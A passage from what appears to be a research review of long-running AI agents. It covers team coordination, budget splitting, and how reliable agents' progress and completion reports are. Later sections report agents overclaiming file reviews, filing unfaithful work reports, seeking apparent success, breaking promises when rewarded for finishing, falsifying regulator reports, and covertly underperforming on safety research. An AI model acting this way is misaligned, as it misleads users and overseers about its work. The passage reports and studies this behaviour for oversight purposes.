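Sharing can also make agents converge on one approach too early. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. This may be why average scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100, but another possible cause is that the forum's index showed agents in these large teams only the newest and unread posts. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) describes a simple safeguard in which each agent must create a numbered folder for an approach before starting on it, and the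 file system lets only one agent create each folder.

The evidence on manager agents is mixed. When Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work, teams did worse than independent agents on the three tasks they tested. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's results only through it. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a similar system, in which an "Advisor" assigns experiments to parallel workers. On four FrontierSWE tasks, it scored an average of 4.95 points more than the best competing system on each task.

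In Zhang and colleagues' system, the harness collects and scores the results instead of the Advisor, which may explain part of the difference. They also used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, but ran each system only once per FrontierSWE task. Their system trailed on all four tasks after a quarter of the budget but led on all four at the end, so a test that stopped at the quarter mark would have reversed the result.

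### Carrying findings into new runs

Agents can also build on earlier runs. After the first tournament, Kim and colleagues kept four summaries and gave them to 16 new agents, each starting with a clean copy of the project. A second tournament then picked the final result. For Claude Opus 4.5 on TerminalBench, average success rose from 47.0% in the first round to 52.5% in the second, and the final result succeeded 59.1% of the time. The new runs took about half as many steps as the first-round runs.

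On 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from seeing summaries of several earlier runs than from seeing just one. Its score rose by 1.0 point when each new run saw one summary, 5.2 points with four random summaries and 8.2 points with four selected ones. The method takes 32 runs plus the summaries and votes, and the study's baseline is a single run, so the results don't show that this is the best use of that much compute.

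The method does badly when the selected summaries are all wrong. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4.5's new runs succeeded 99.2% of the time when all four summaries came from successful runs and 0.1% when none did. Much of that gap must come from task difficulty, since hard tasks produce more failed runs. But the number of tasks on which all 16 runs failed rose in the second round, which suggests that bad summaries misled some agents.

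A new run can also start with the files. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on open-ended tasks tend to settle on one approach and keep refining it. Eight runs on the same problem finished with scores between 68 and 100, and the gaps remained even after much more compute. The agents stuck to their early choices even after compaction.

The method starts four agents from scratch, gives each about 6% of the budget, and lets the best one continue. When a third of the budget is spent, and again at two-thirds, the harness makes four copies of the current agent's files and starts a new agent on each copy with an empty conversation. Each new agent gets another 6%, and the best one continues. The rejected agents use about 54% of the budget, so less than half goes to the work that is kept.

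Even so, Fork-and-Flush had a higher average score on 12 of 13 tasks than either one long run or the best of four shorter runs at equal cost. On the AtCoder problem, it averaged 57.5 points, compared with 23.7 for one long run and 20.7 for the best of four. The exception was a code-breaking task, where Fork-and-Flush averaged 144.6 and one long run averaged 155.3.

Fork-and-Flush averaged 0.78 across all 13 tasks, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four, when each task's scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. This scale exaggerates some differences. On one task, all three methods averaged between 72.6 and 72.8 points, yet that task counts as much as the AtCoder problem.

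Clearing the conversation and branching both improved the results. On 11 of the tasks, a single run averaged 0.45, clearing without branching averaged 0.55, branching without clearing averaged 0.57, and doing both averaged 0.71. A new agent can keep useful code without inheriting the reasoning that led to it. In the replays by Zheng and colleagues, restarting after a period without progress did badly, but those restarts also discarded the files.

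### Choosing how to divide a budget

Starting a second run makes sense only if each run is long enough for the agent to make progress. *SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested this with agents that write control programs for simulated robots. On the hardest set of tasks, it compared one two-hour session with the best of three 40-minute sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically first succeeded after 21 and 36 minutes, and they scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher with the three short sessions. The other three models typically needed about an hour or more, and they scored between 5 and 24 points lower with the short sessions. Kimi K3 submitted a program in only 10% of its short sessions, compared with 68% of its long ones.

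To choose a run length, someone with many similar tasks can make a few long runs, record when each first succeeds, and split the budget into runs comfortably longer than those times. A task that no run finishes in the available time needs a longer run, or a method such as Fork-and-Flush that keeps the files.

Parallel runs also need to differ to be useful. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues measured this with three small models on logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Results varied most between runs when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and hardly at all when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard. Extra runs are therefore most useful on tasks an agent can partly do. This could also explain why newer models gain less from extra runs on existing benchmarks. If so, they may gain more again on harder tasks.

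A better model may be cheaper than more runs. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that running Kimi K2.6 three times on every TerminalBench task instead of once added 4.8 points and cost $91.65. A single run of a proprietary model scored 5.5 points higher and cost $65, but with a cheaper form of compaction, the three Kimi runs cost $58.01. The comparison can also depend on whether agents work together. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that, at equal cost, teams of Qwen agents beat independent GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks.

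One longer run is usually better when no one can reliably pick the best result, when the environment can't be copied, or when most of the work builds on what the agent has already done. Several runs make more sense when a verifier exists, each run has time to succeed and the results vary. Several agents are also more suitable when there is a deadline. In Zhang and colleagues' system, going from one worker to 15 cut the elapsed time by a factor of about seven.

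## How accurate are an agent's reports of its progress?

Someone who has left an agent working for hours has to decide whether to let it continue, restart it or stop it. Without a verifier, they may have to rely mainly on the agent's messages, such as "90% done" or "about 20 minutes left". These messages are often wrong, and even a correct percentage can mislead a user who doesn't know what it measures.

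### What "90% done" can mean

A progress percentage can measure the share of planned subtasks the agent has marked complete, of tests that pass, or of total effort already spent. It can also be the chance that the run will eventually succeed. The table gives an invented example of an agent rebuilding a program. The plan has 10 subtasks, there are 200 tests, and the run will take 20 hours if it finishes.

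| Measure | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks ticked off | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Tests passed | 15% | 85% | 99% |
| Work spent | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of finishing | 30% | 35% | 40% |

All of these figures are correct, but the gap between the highest and the lowest grows from 20 points to 60. The agent marks a subtask as done when it has written the code, whether or not the code handles every case. After 12 hours only two tests still fail, but a design mistake causes both failures. Undoing it takes another eight hours, and most runs in this position never do.

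An agent can count subtasks and tests, but to report the share of its total working time it has used, it has to forecast how much more time it needs. If it has worked for a time *e* and expects to need *r* more, the share is *e*/(*e* + *r*). An agent that has worked for 60 minutes and expects to need another 20 would report 75%. If it actually needs another 60, the correct figure was 50%.

The chance of finishing is a different kind of quantity. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at step *t* as an estimate of

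*P*(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ)

where *Y* is 1 if the run eventually solves the task and *h*ₜ is everything that has happened in it so far. The paper uses eventual success rather than the correctness of the current step because a long task often has several good next steps. By this measure, an agent can be at 95% before it has started an easy task. The figure can also fall as the work advances, for instance when a test exposes a serious flaw.

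### Stage labels

Stage labels are coarser than percentages but easier to check. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) studied them on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers with problems such as slow mobile data. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remains, or completed.

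To find the true stage, the researchers' software replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment. It then checked the environment's state, such as whether the connection now met the required speed, before looking at the agent's label. The state can't show whether an agent has gathered enough information to act, so either of the first two labels counted as correct until the agent had changed something.

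Eleven models attempted all 114 telecom tasks, but four of them usually left out the label. The table shows how often the other seven gave the correct label, and how often Claude Opus 5 did on 106 of the tasks.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
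| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 54% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | >99% | 100% | 48% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, a data format, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third. The original scoring program rejected wrapped labels and gave GPT-6 Astra zero at every stage, so the table uses the scores after the researchers stripped the wrapper. Those scores better reflect how accurate the labels were, but a harness with equally strict parsing could not have used any of GPT-6 Astra's replies.

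Five of the eight models were least accurate mid-task. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong labels at that point named an earlier stage, so they mostly understated their progress. The rest claimed completion too early.

GPT-6 Astra was right at all 726 mid-task points but at only 65 of the 135 points after completion. Its errors after completion were all labels for an earlier stage, the only error possible there because completion is the last stage. The model may have applied "completed" by a different standard from the benchmark's. It never used the label at the 18 points after it had transferred a customer to a human, though the transfer finished the task. On other tasks, it never used the label at the 42 points after completion but before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved. A careful support worker might also keep a case open until the customer confirms. Wang and colleagues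 identified confirmations by keywords, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

StageIF is a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Because the conversations are fixed in advance, researchers can request a report at any stage. Six of the seven models in the main test were clearly more accurate in their reports once the task was complete, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B reported correctly 98% of the time after completion but only 3% of the time when one step was done and another remained.

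Most failures on StageIF were missing labels or tool calls made in place of a report. Stating the true stage in the prompt generally helped little, so losing track of the task probably didn't cause these failures. A reminder at the end of the prompt raised scores by at most 9.3 points. A low StageIF score is therefore stronger evidence that a model doesn't follow reporting instructions than that it doesn't know how far it has got.

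Agents' reports could also change when the task stayed the same. When the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of the points tested, averaged over nine models. An agent might reasonably mean that its own part is finished, but a user who reads "completed" will assume that the whole task is finished.

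### Overestimates late in a run

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for more detailed reports. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each controlled a simulated person in 100 household tasks, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. In every round, the agent saw an image and a text description of its surroundings. It reported which of the task's requirements it had met so far, whether its last action had made progress, and which requirements it expected to have met by the end. It also gave its confidence in each answer.

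The researchers checked the reports against the simulator's internal state. In about half of the runs, they also made some actions fail or undid earlier work, for example by making the agent drop an object.

All eight models overestimated their current progress more in later stages than in earlier ones. Their later estimates of the share of requirements met were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high. Yang and colleagues suggest that early reports are easier because almost nothing is done yet, so "none" is usually right. Later, the agent has to check whether each new action worked and whether its earlier work still holds.

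The models' forecasts of the final outcome improved over the same period. Before starting, they predicted that they would meet nearly every requirement, and they lowered their forecasts towards the true result as the work went on. Forecasting gets easier as fewer actions remain. Even after the run ended, the models generally overestimated how much they had achieved.

Many of the errors came from treating activity as progress. One agent, told to eat bread, ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the tested models, classified GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports and attributed 71% of them to wrong objects. The agents also failed to notice when they lost progress. After one agent picked up a mop, the researchers made it drop the mop, and it reported "no change" with 99% confidence.

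A false report of progress could also distort a model's forecast of its final completion. When a model made a false report and revised its forecast in the same round, the forecast rose by an average of 30.6 points while its accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

The tasks were short, with at most 15 rounds, and required the agent to interpret images. A coding agent can rerun its tests, so its errors may be smaller. But it also has to check that old features still work after each change, and it makes far more changes in a run of several hours.

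### How both results can be right

Near the end of a task, the newest models in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* understated their progress, while those in *EmbodiedMonitor* overstated it. The results are compatible because the studies looked at different moments. The last column in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* includes only completed tasks, for which an overestimate is impossible. The late stage in *EmbodiedMonitor* covers roughly the last third of an agent's reports, including reports from runs that never finished, so overestimates were possible.

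The studies also scored different kinds of reports, percentages in *EmbodiedMonitor* and labels on τ²-bench. Suppose an agent has met three of a task's five requirements but thinks it has met four. *EmbodiedMonitor* would count that as an overestimate of 20 percentage points, but on τ²-bench the label "something changed but work remains" would be right. That label would be wrong once the agent had met all five requirements, even if it was still waiting for the user's confirmation. GPT-6 Astra's perfect mid-task score therefore doesn't show that it could have given an accurate percentage.

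### Forecasts made during a run

An agent's confidence that it will succeed isn't much use until the agent has nearly finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with a score of 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and 0.85 at the final step.

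Agents often abandon one line of search for another, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. Confidence predicted the outcome better after the last switch. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to restart, rather than interrupting a run because its confidence is low. A coding agent that keeps building on the same files may switch less often, so its early confidence could be a better predictor.

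Agents also tend to underestimate how much work is left. In all 20 combinations of model and environment that Lin and colleagues tested, models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them, and weaker models were more optimistic. The models gave their estimates as ranges, but even in the best combination the range contained the true value only about half the time. On software bugs, Claude Opus 4.7's ranges contained it 30% of the time. The estimates changed during the runs, but they did not always become more accurate.

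### Estimates of time

Language models have no internal clock. An agent can read timestamps or run a command that returns the time, but the time it takes to generate text depends on hardware and network conditions that it usually can't observe.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested older models on 68 tasks, most of which took seconds. At the median, GPT-5 predicted 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o predicted 3.6 times. GPT-5 also correctly picked the slower task in two of 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was faster. This suggests it judged time by how difficult the task sounded. In a small test with six multi-step tasks, forecasts were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o said it had spent 30 seconds on tasks that had run for ten minutes.

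In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, all at maximum effort. In separate experiments, the researchers told the agents how long to work, asked them to forecast how long a task would take, and asked how long a finished run had taken. In the table, a miss of 2× means half or double the right time.

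| Agent | Ended within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss on a requested time | Typical miss on a forecast | Typical miss afterwards, without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9× | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8× | 3.8× | 5.4× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2× | 2.9× | about 2.6× |

GPT-6 Astra was good at working for a requested time but not at predicting how long it would take when no time was requested. To meet a request, an agent only has to check the clock and keep working, but to predict its time, it has to know how much work the task involves. When the requested time for a task increased 16-fold, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times and Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped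 the two models' harnesses on a smaller set of tasks, so it comes mainly from the models.

Agents that worked until the deadline didn't always do useful work. In the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent issued a sleep command after apparently finishing in 14 and rechecked earlier work in 74. Rechecking may have had some value, but sleeping only used up time. The longest working time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same for nearly two-thirds of tasks and higher for only about a quarter. Each agent ran each task once per requested time, so chance explains some of those changes.

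The agents overestimated how long they would take in 63% to 83% of cases, whereas Lin and colleagues found that models underestimate the resources they still need. Models may base time estimates on their training data, which shows how long people take but offers little such guidance for tokens. Lin and colleagues also asked for estimates during the run, when later problems may not yet be apparent.

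The newer agents were much better at estimating elapsed time afterwards, as long as they could see time cues. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when the record of its run contained timestamps and similar evidence, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed that evidence. Much of that increase came from short exam questions, and excluding them lowers the 5.4 to 1.7. An agent's statement of how long it has worked is therefore best treated as a guess unless the agent had access to time cues.

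### Stagnation mistaken for progress

An agent can report steady improvement while its work gets no better. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. After each edit, a program that the agent could not access simulated visitors and counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement after each of the 54 edits, but in 56% of cases sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen.

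In one run, an agent's first three edits to a website raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, partly by removing unnecessary steps. The next three, which included adding a customer testimonial, lowered them to 91. The agent reported all six edits as improvements, and the site kept them all because the harness relied on those reports. The agent's expectations were right for the early edits, which fixed obvious problems. Once those problems ran out, its ideas still sounded sensible but no longer worked.

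A stronger model that reviewed the edits without seeing the sign-ups also misjudged many of them. About 44% of the edits it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. In a second task, where the goal was a list of requirements that anyone could check in the files, the reviewer accepted no useless edits.

Sites averaged 33 sign-ups at the start. The final average was 77 when the harness relied on the agent, 87 when it relied on the reviewer and 113 when it kept only edits that raised the measured number of sign-ups. The average was still 110 when the harness told the agent only whether its edit had been accepted, and not the number of sign-ups. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the harness rejecting bad edits.

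Each average comes from only three runs, and the simulated visitors follow simple rules that the agent couldn't have known. A testimonial might attract real customers, but the agent was wrong to report its expectation as a measured result. Park and Choi also note that bad changes can improve the measured number. Removing email verification raised sign-ups, but some of the extra accounts might not have belonged to real customers.

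### Reading a progress report

A useful report gives counts rather than a percentage. "168 of 200 tests pass, including all that passed yesterday" is easier to check than "84% done". The harness or the user should run the tests, because the agent may not have rerun them since its last change. Elapsed time and tokens used should also come from the harness. For work outside software, the equivalent is to check whatever the agent was supposed to change, such as a database record or the number of sign-ups.

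For an open-ended task, it helps to know the best measured score so far, when the run reached it and, if a reference score exists, how far the best score is from it. The best evidence for a run's chance of finishing is how often earlier runs succeeded from a similar position. Without earlier runs, the agent's own estimate of that chance is best treated as a rough guess, especially before the run ends.

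A sequence of reports can show whether the work is still advancing. Suppose an agent reports 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% over four hours, while the number of passing tests goes from 150 to 168, stays there and then drops to 167. The last report alone suggests that the job is nearly finished, but the sequence shows that measured progress stopped after the second hour and that a recent change broke something. An estimate of "20 minutes left" that stays the same for two hours is a similar warning.

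An agent's repeated reports don't confirm one another, because the same misunderstanding can affect all of them. Among τ²-bench runs with at least two mid-task reports, every mid-task label was wrong in 67% of GPT-4.1's runs, 67% of GPT-5.5's and 44% of Claude Sonnet 5's. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the models kept the same forecast in 87.5% of pairs of consecutive reports, and most of those forecasts predicted complete success.

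Changes in an agent's confidence during a run can give some indication of whether its answer is right. In Li and colleagues' study, final confidence was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. But combining the confidence scores from earlier steps barely improved predictions made halfway through the run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that the pattern of a model's token probabilities over a whole run usually predicted success better than a single average. Signals from inside the model predicted it better still, but users of closed models can't access them.

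Someone who runs many similar tasks can also correct an agent's usual bias. Yang and colleagues adjusted each model's stated confidence according to how often it had been right on other tasks, which brought confidence closer to accuracy for all eight models. The adjustment doesn't identify which reports are wrong. But in most models, the original confidence was higher for correct reports than for wrong ones, so a user who doesn't have time to check every report can sensibly start with the least confident.

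## Can a final report that the work is done be trusted?

The agent's closing message is often the only account of the work that the user reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to check all 100 files in a project for security problems. The table shows four ways the run could end.

| Kind of report | What the agent did | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report of finished work | Read all 100 files | "I read every file" |
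| Honest report of unfinished work | Read 60 files | "I read 60 of the 100 files" |
| Mistaken belief | Read 80 files, because its command for listing them skipped a folder | "I read every file" |
| Overclaim | Listed all 100 files but read 60 | "I read every file" |

The user gets the same message in three of the four cases. The agent's record is enough to expose the overclaim, but someone has to look at the project itself to expose the mistaken belief, because nothing in the record contradicts the claim. An overclaim isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may have lost count or never checked. The work can still be good if the 60 files happened to contain all the problems.

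### File reviews that agents could have finished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The tasks are to plan a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents, check 240 mathematical proofs, audit a billing service's security (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). All the files for a task fit in the context window of every proprietary model tested, so lack of room couldn't explain why those models skipped some.

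Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line agents, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to look successful and included a request to explain how they had scoped their reviews.

The researchers' software used each run's record to identify which files the agent had opened. The standard was very lenient, because a file counted if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool's output, including the output of subagents, which are extra agents that the main one starts to do part of the work. If the agent had missed at least one file, Claude Opus 4.8 read the final report and judged whether it disclosed the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage. When Opus 4.8 repeated these judgments eight times, it gave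 the same verdict every time for 91% of the reports.

Agents opened every file in 366 runs (32%). In the other 774, they admitted 152 times that they hadn't opened every file, didn't mention it 213 times, and explicitly claimed full coverage 409 times. So 80% of the incomplete runs (622) ended with a misleading report.

Some claims were far from true. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them.

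The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their work was incomplete missed even more (77%), partly because many of those runs were on the proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot. But their users knew that some work remained.

### What a clean report is worth

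Someone reading a report with no disclosed gap wants to know how likely it is that the work is complete. If *c* is the share of runs that are complete and *m* is the share of incomplete runs that disclose no gap, that probability is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*)

This assumes that agents never disclose a gap when they have opened every file. With *c* at 0.32 and *m* at 0.80, about 37% of runs with a clean report are complete. The run counts give the same result: 366 / (366 + 622) = 0.37. The user could have expected 32% of runs to be complete before reading any report, so a clean report added very little information.

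| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs with no disclosed gap | Clean reports that were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 29% |
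| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% | 0% |

The last column uses the same calculation for each model, and its figures are, if anything, too high. Nobody checked whether the complete runs disclosed other gaps, such as files the agent had only skimmed, and any that did would lower the figures. A run counted as complete if the agent saw at least one line of every file, but agents read every line in only 19% of all runs.

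The 37% doesn't carry over to other tasks, because it depends heavily on how often agents finish. If they had been no more honest about unfinished reviews but had completed 90% of all reviews, 92% of clean reports would have been complete, compared with 6% if they had completed only 5%. Smyth and colleagues also deliberately made the tasks large and tedious, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. Skipping a file causes no error message, whereas an unfinished program often fails a test that the agent can see. Several of the models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, now have successors.

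### Reports from real development work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 435 work reports from ordinary use. The reports came from a sample of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work before it, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and more than one in 100 of those.

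This figure matches the one from OverclaimBench only by coincidence. OverclaimBench found that 37% of clean reports were true, whereas the 37% here is the share of reports that contained something untrue or unsupported. A report with one wrong detail counts as unfaithful even if the work was finished. "Unfaithful" is also a broader category than "overclaim", because it includes claims that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it, some of which are honest mistakes.

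Yang and colleagues sorted by type a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success, 13% misreported what the agent had done or observed, 12% gave faulty technical explanations, and 8% credited evidence to the wrong file, feature or version. (Some claims fit more than one category.) Users probably notice a feature that doesn't work more easily than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the wrong claims that nobody challenges.

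Many of the overstated reports came from agents that had done real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposed code change) that the user wanted updated stayed the same. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. A third raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page, but the interface still requested only 100.

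These reports were hard to doubt because the tests had passed and the service was healthy. The agents mistakenly treated one successful step as proof that the whole task was done.

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These figures include finishing or repairing the work, so not all of the extra time and messages were due to the false report. They also leave out problems that nobody noticed, which could be the most serious.

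### Does training reward the appearance of success?

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that are hard to check. The models often skipped the trickier parts, then wrote long lists of accomplishments that implied they had finished. Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, which means trying to appear successful, possibly at the expense of doing well. He doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage.

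Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens behavior a grader scores highly. If the grader can't detect that part of a task is missing, an agent that skips that part without saying so scores as well as one that does it, and an agent that admits skipping it may score worse than both.

Part of this explanation has experimental support. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required.

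A version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's beliefs about its grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a similar effect in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

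This is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. It is weaker evidence about false completion reports, because breaking a promise is a different behaviour and these versions of o3 lacked the safety training that released models receive.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 94% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench had misleading reports. The training didn't solve the problem for this kind of task, but it may have reduced it, and there was no version of the models without the training to compare them with.

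Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the cause might be easy training tasks rather than faulty graders. If the tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, nothing in training would have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks where the work is long but claiming to have done it is still easy. Fixing this would require harder training tasks, whereas better graders would be enough if grading were the cause. Nobody seems to have run the training experiment that would tell the two explanations apart.

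According to Smyth and colleagues, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside AI companies, found more cheating on METR's hardest tasks and cases in which agents had fabricated or misleadingly presented their accomplishments. These findings are consistent with either account. Misreporting can also have a narrower cause. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks.

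### Subagents and weak self-checking

An agent that delegates work may repeat what its subagents told it. Smyth and colleagues quote a warning in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". To see how much this matters, they ran six Claude and GPT models 1,200 more times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

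| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened every file | 43% | 68% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Runs that falsely claimed full coverage | 35% | 16% |
| Incomplete runs with a misleading report | 81% | 94% |
| Clean reports that were complete | 48% | 69% |

Agents working alone overclaimed in more than a third of runs, so claims relayed from subagents can't be the main cause. Requiring subagents made reports on the remaining incomplete runs more misleading, perhaps because the main agent didn't know directly what its subagents had skipped. Smyth and colleagues are right to conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. But users would still be better off with required subagents, because agents finished more often and a clean report was therefore more trustworthy (last row, calculated from their counts).

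Agents also check their own work poorly. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarises what Anthropic reported about 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, describes the model skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Smyth and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they gave a model one flawed proof to review. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It seems to have recognised a familiar proof instead of reading the one it was given.

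This can explain why an agent misses a defect in a file it has opened. It is less convincing when an agent opens one proof and claims to have read 240, because even a careless look at its own record would show otherwise. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. So the model usually had the information it needed, but didn't look for it or didn't volunteer it. The question may also hint that something is wrong, which makes an admission more likely, so the admission can't show what the model "knew" when it wrote the report.

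Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session with failed tests and missing features, and asked for a summary. Digital Applied reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65% of the time, while Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete runs. One likely reason for the difference is that the failures in Anthropic's test are visible in the record, while an agent can notice an unopened file only by comparing what it read with what it was supposed to read. Another possible reason is that Fable 5 was describing someone else's work in Anthropic's test and its own in OverclaimBench. The two tests differ in too many ways to decide between these reasons.

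Another general weakness of developers' honesty tests is that models may recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about Claude Mythos 5.2, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural audits. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model look better or worse. Honesty also does not improve with every release. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

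The evidence suggests that subagents are a minor cause, but training and weak self-checking are hard to separate. They may be the same problem, since training gives a model no incentive to check its claims if the grader never penalises unchecked ones. Greater general ability doesn't seem to solve it. In the delegation experiment, the more capable models in both the Claude and GPT families were just as likely as the less capable ones to mislead after an incomplete review, though each family had only three models.

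### Comparing claims with the record

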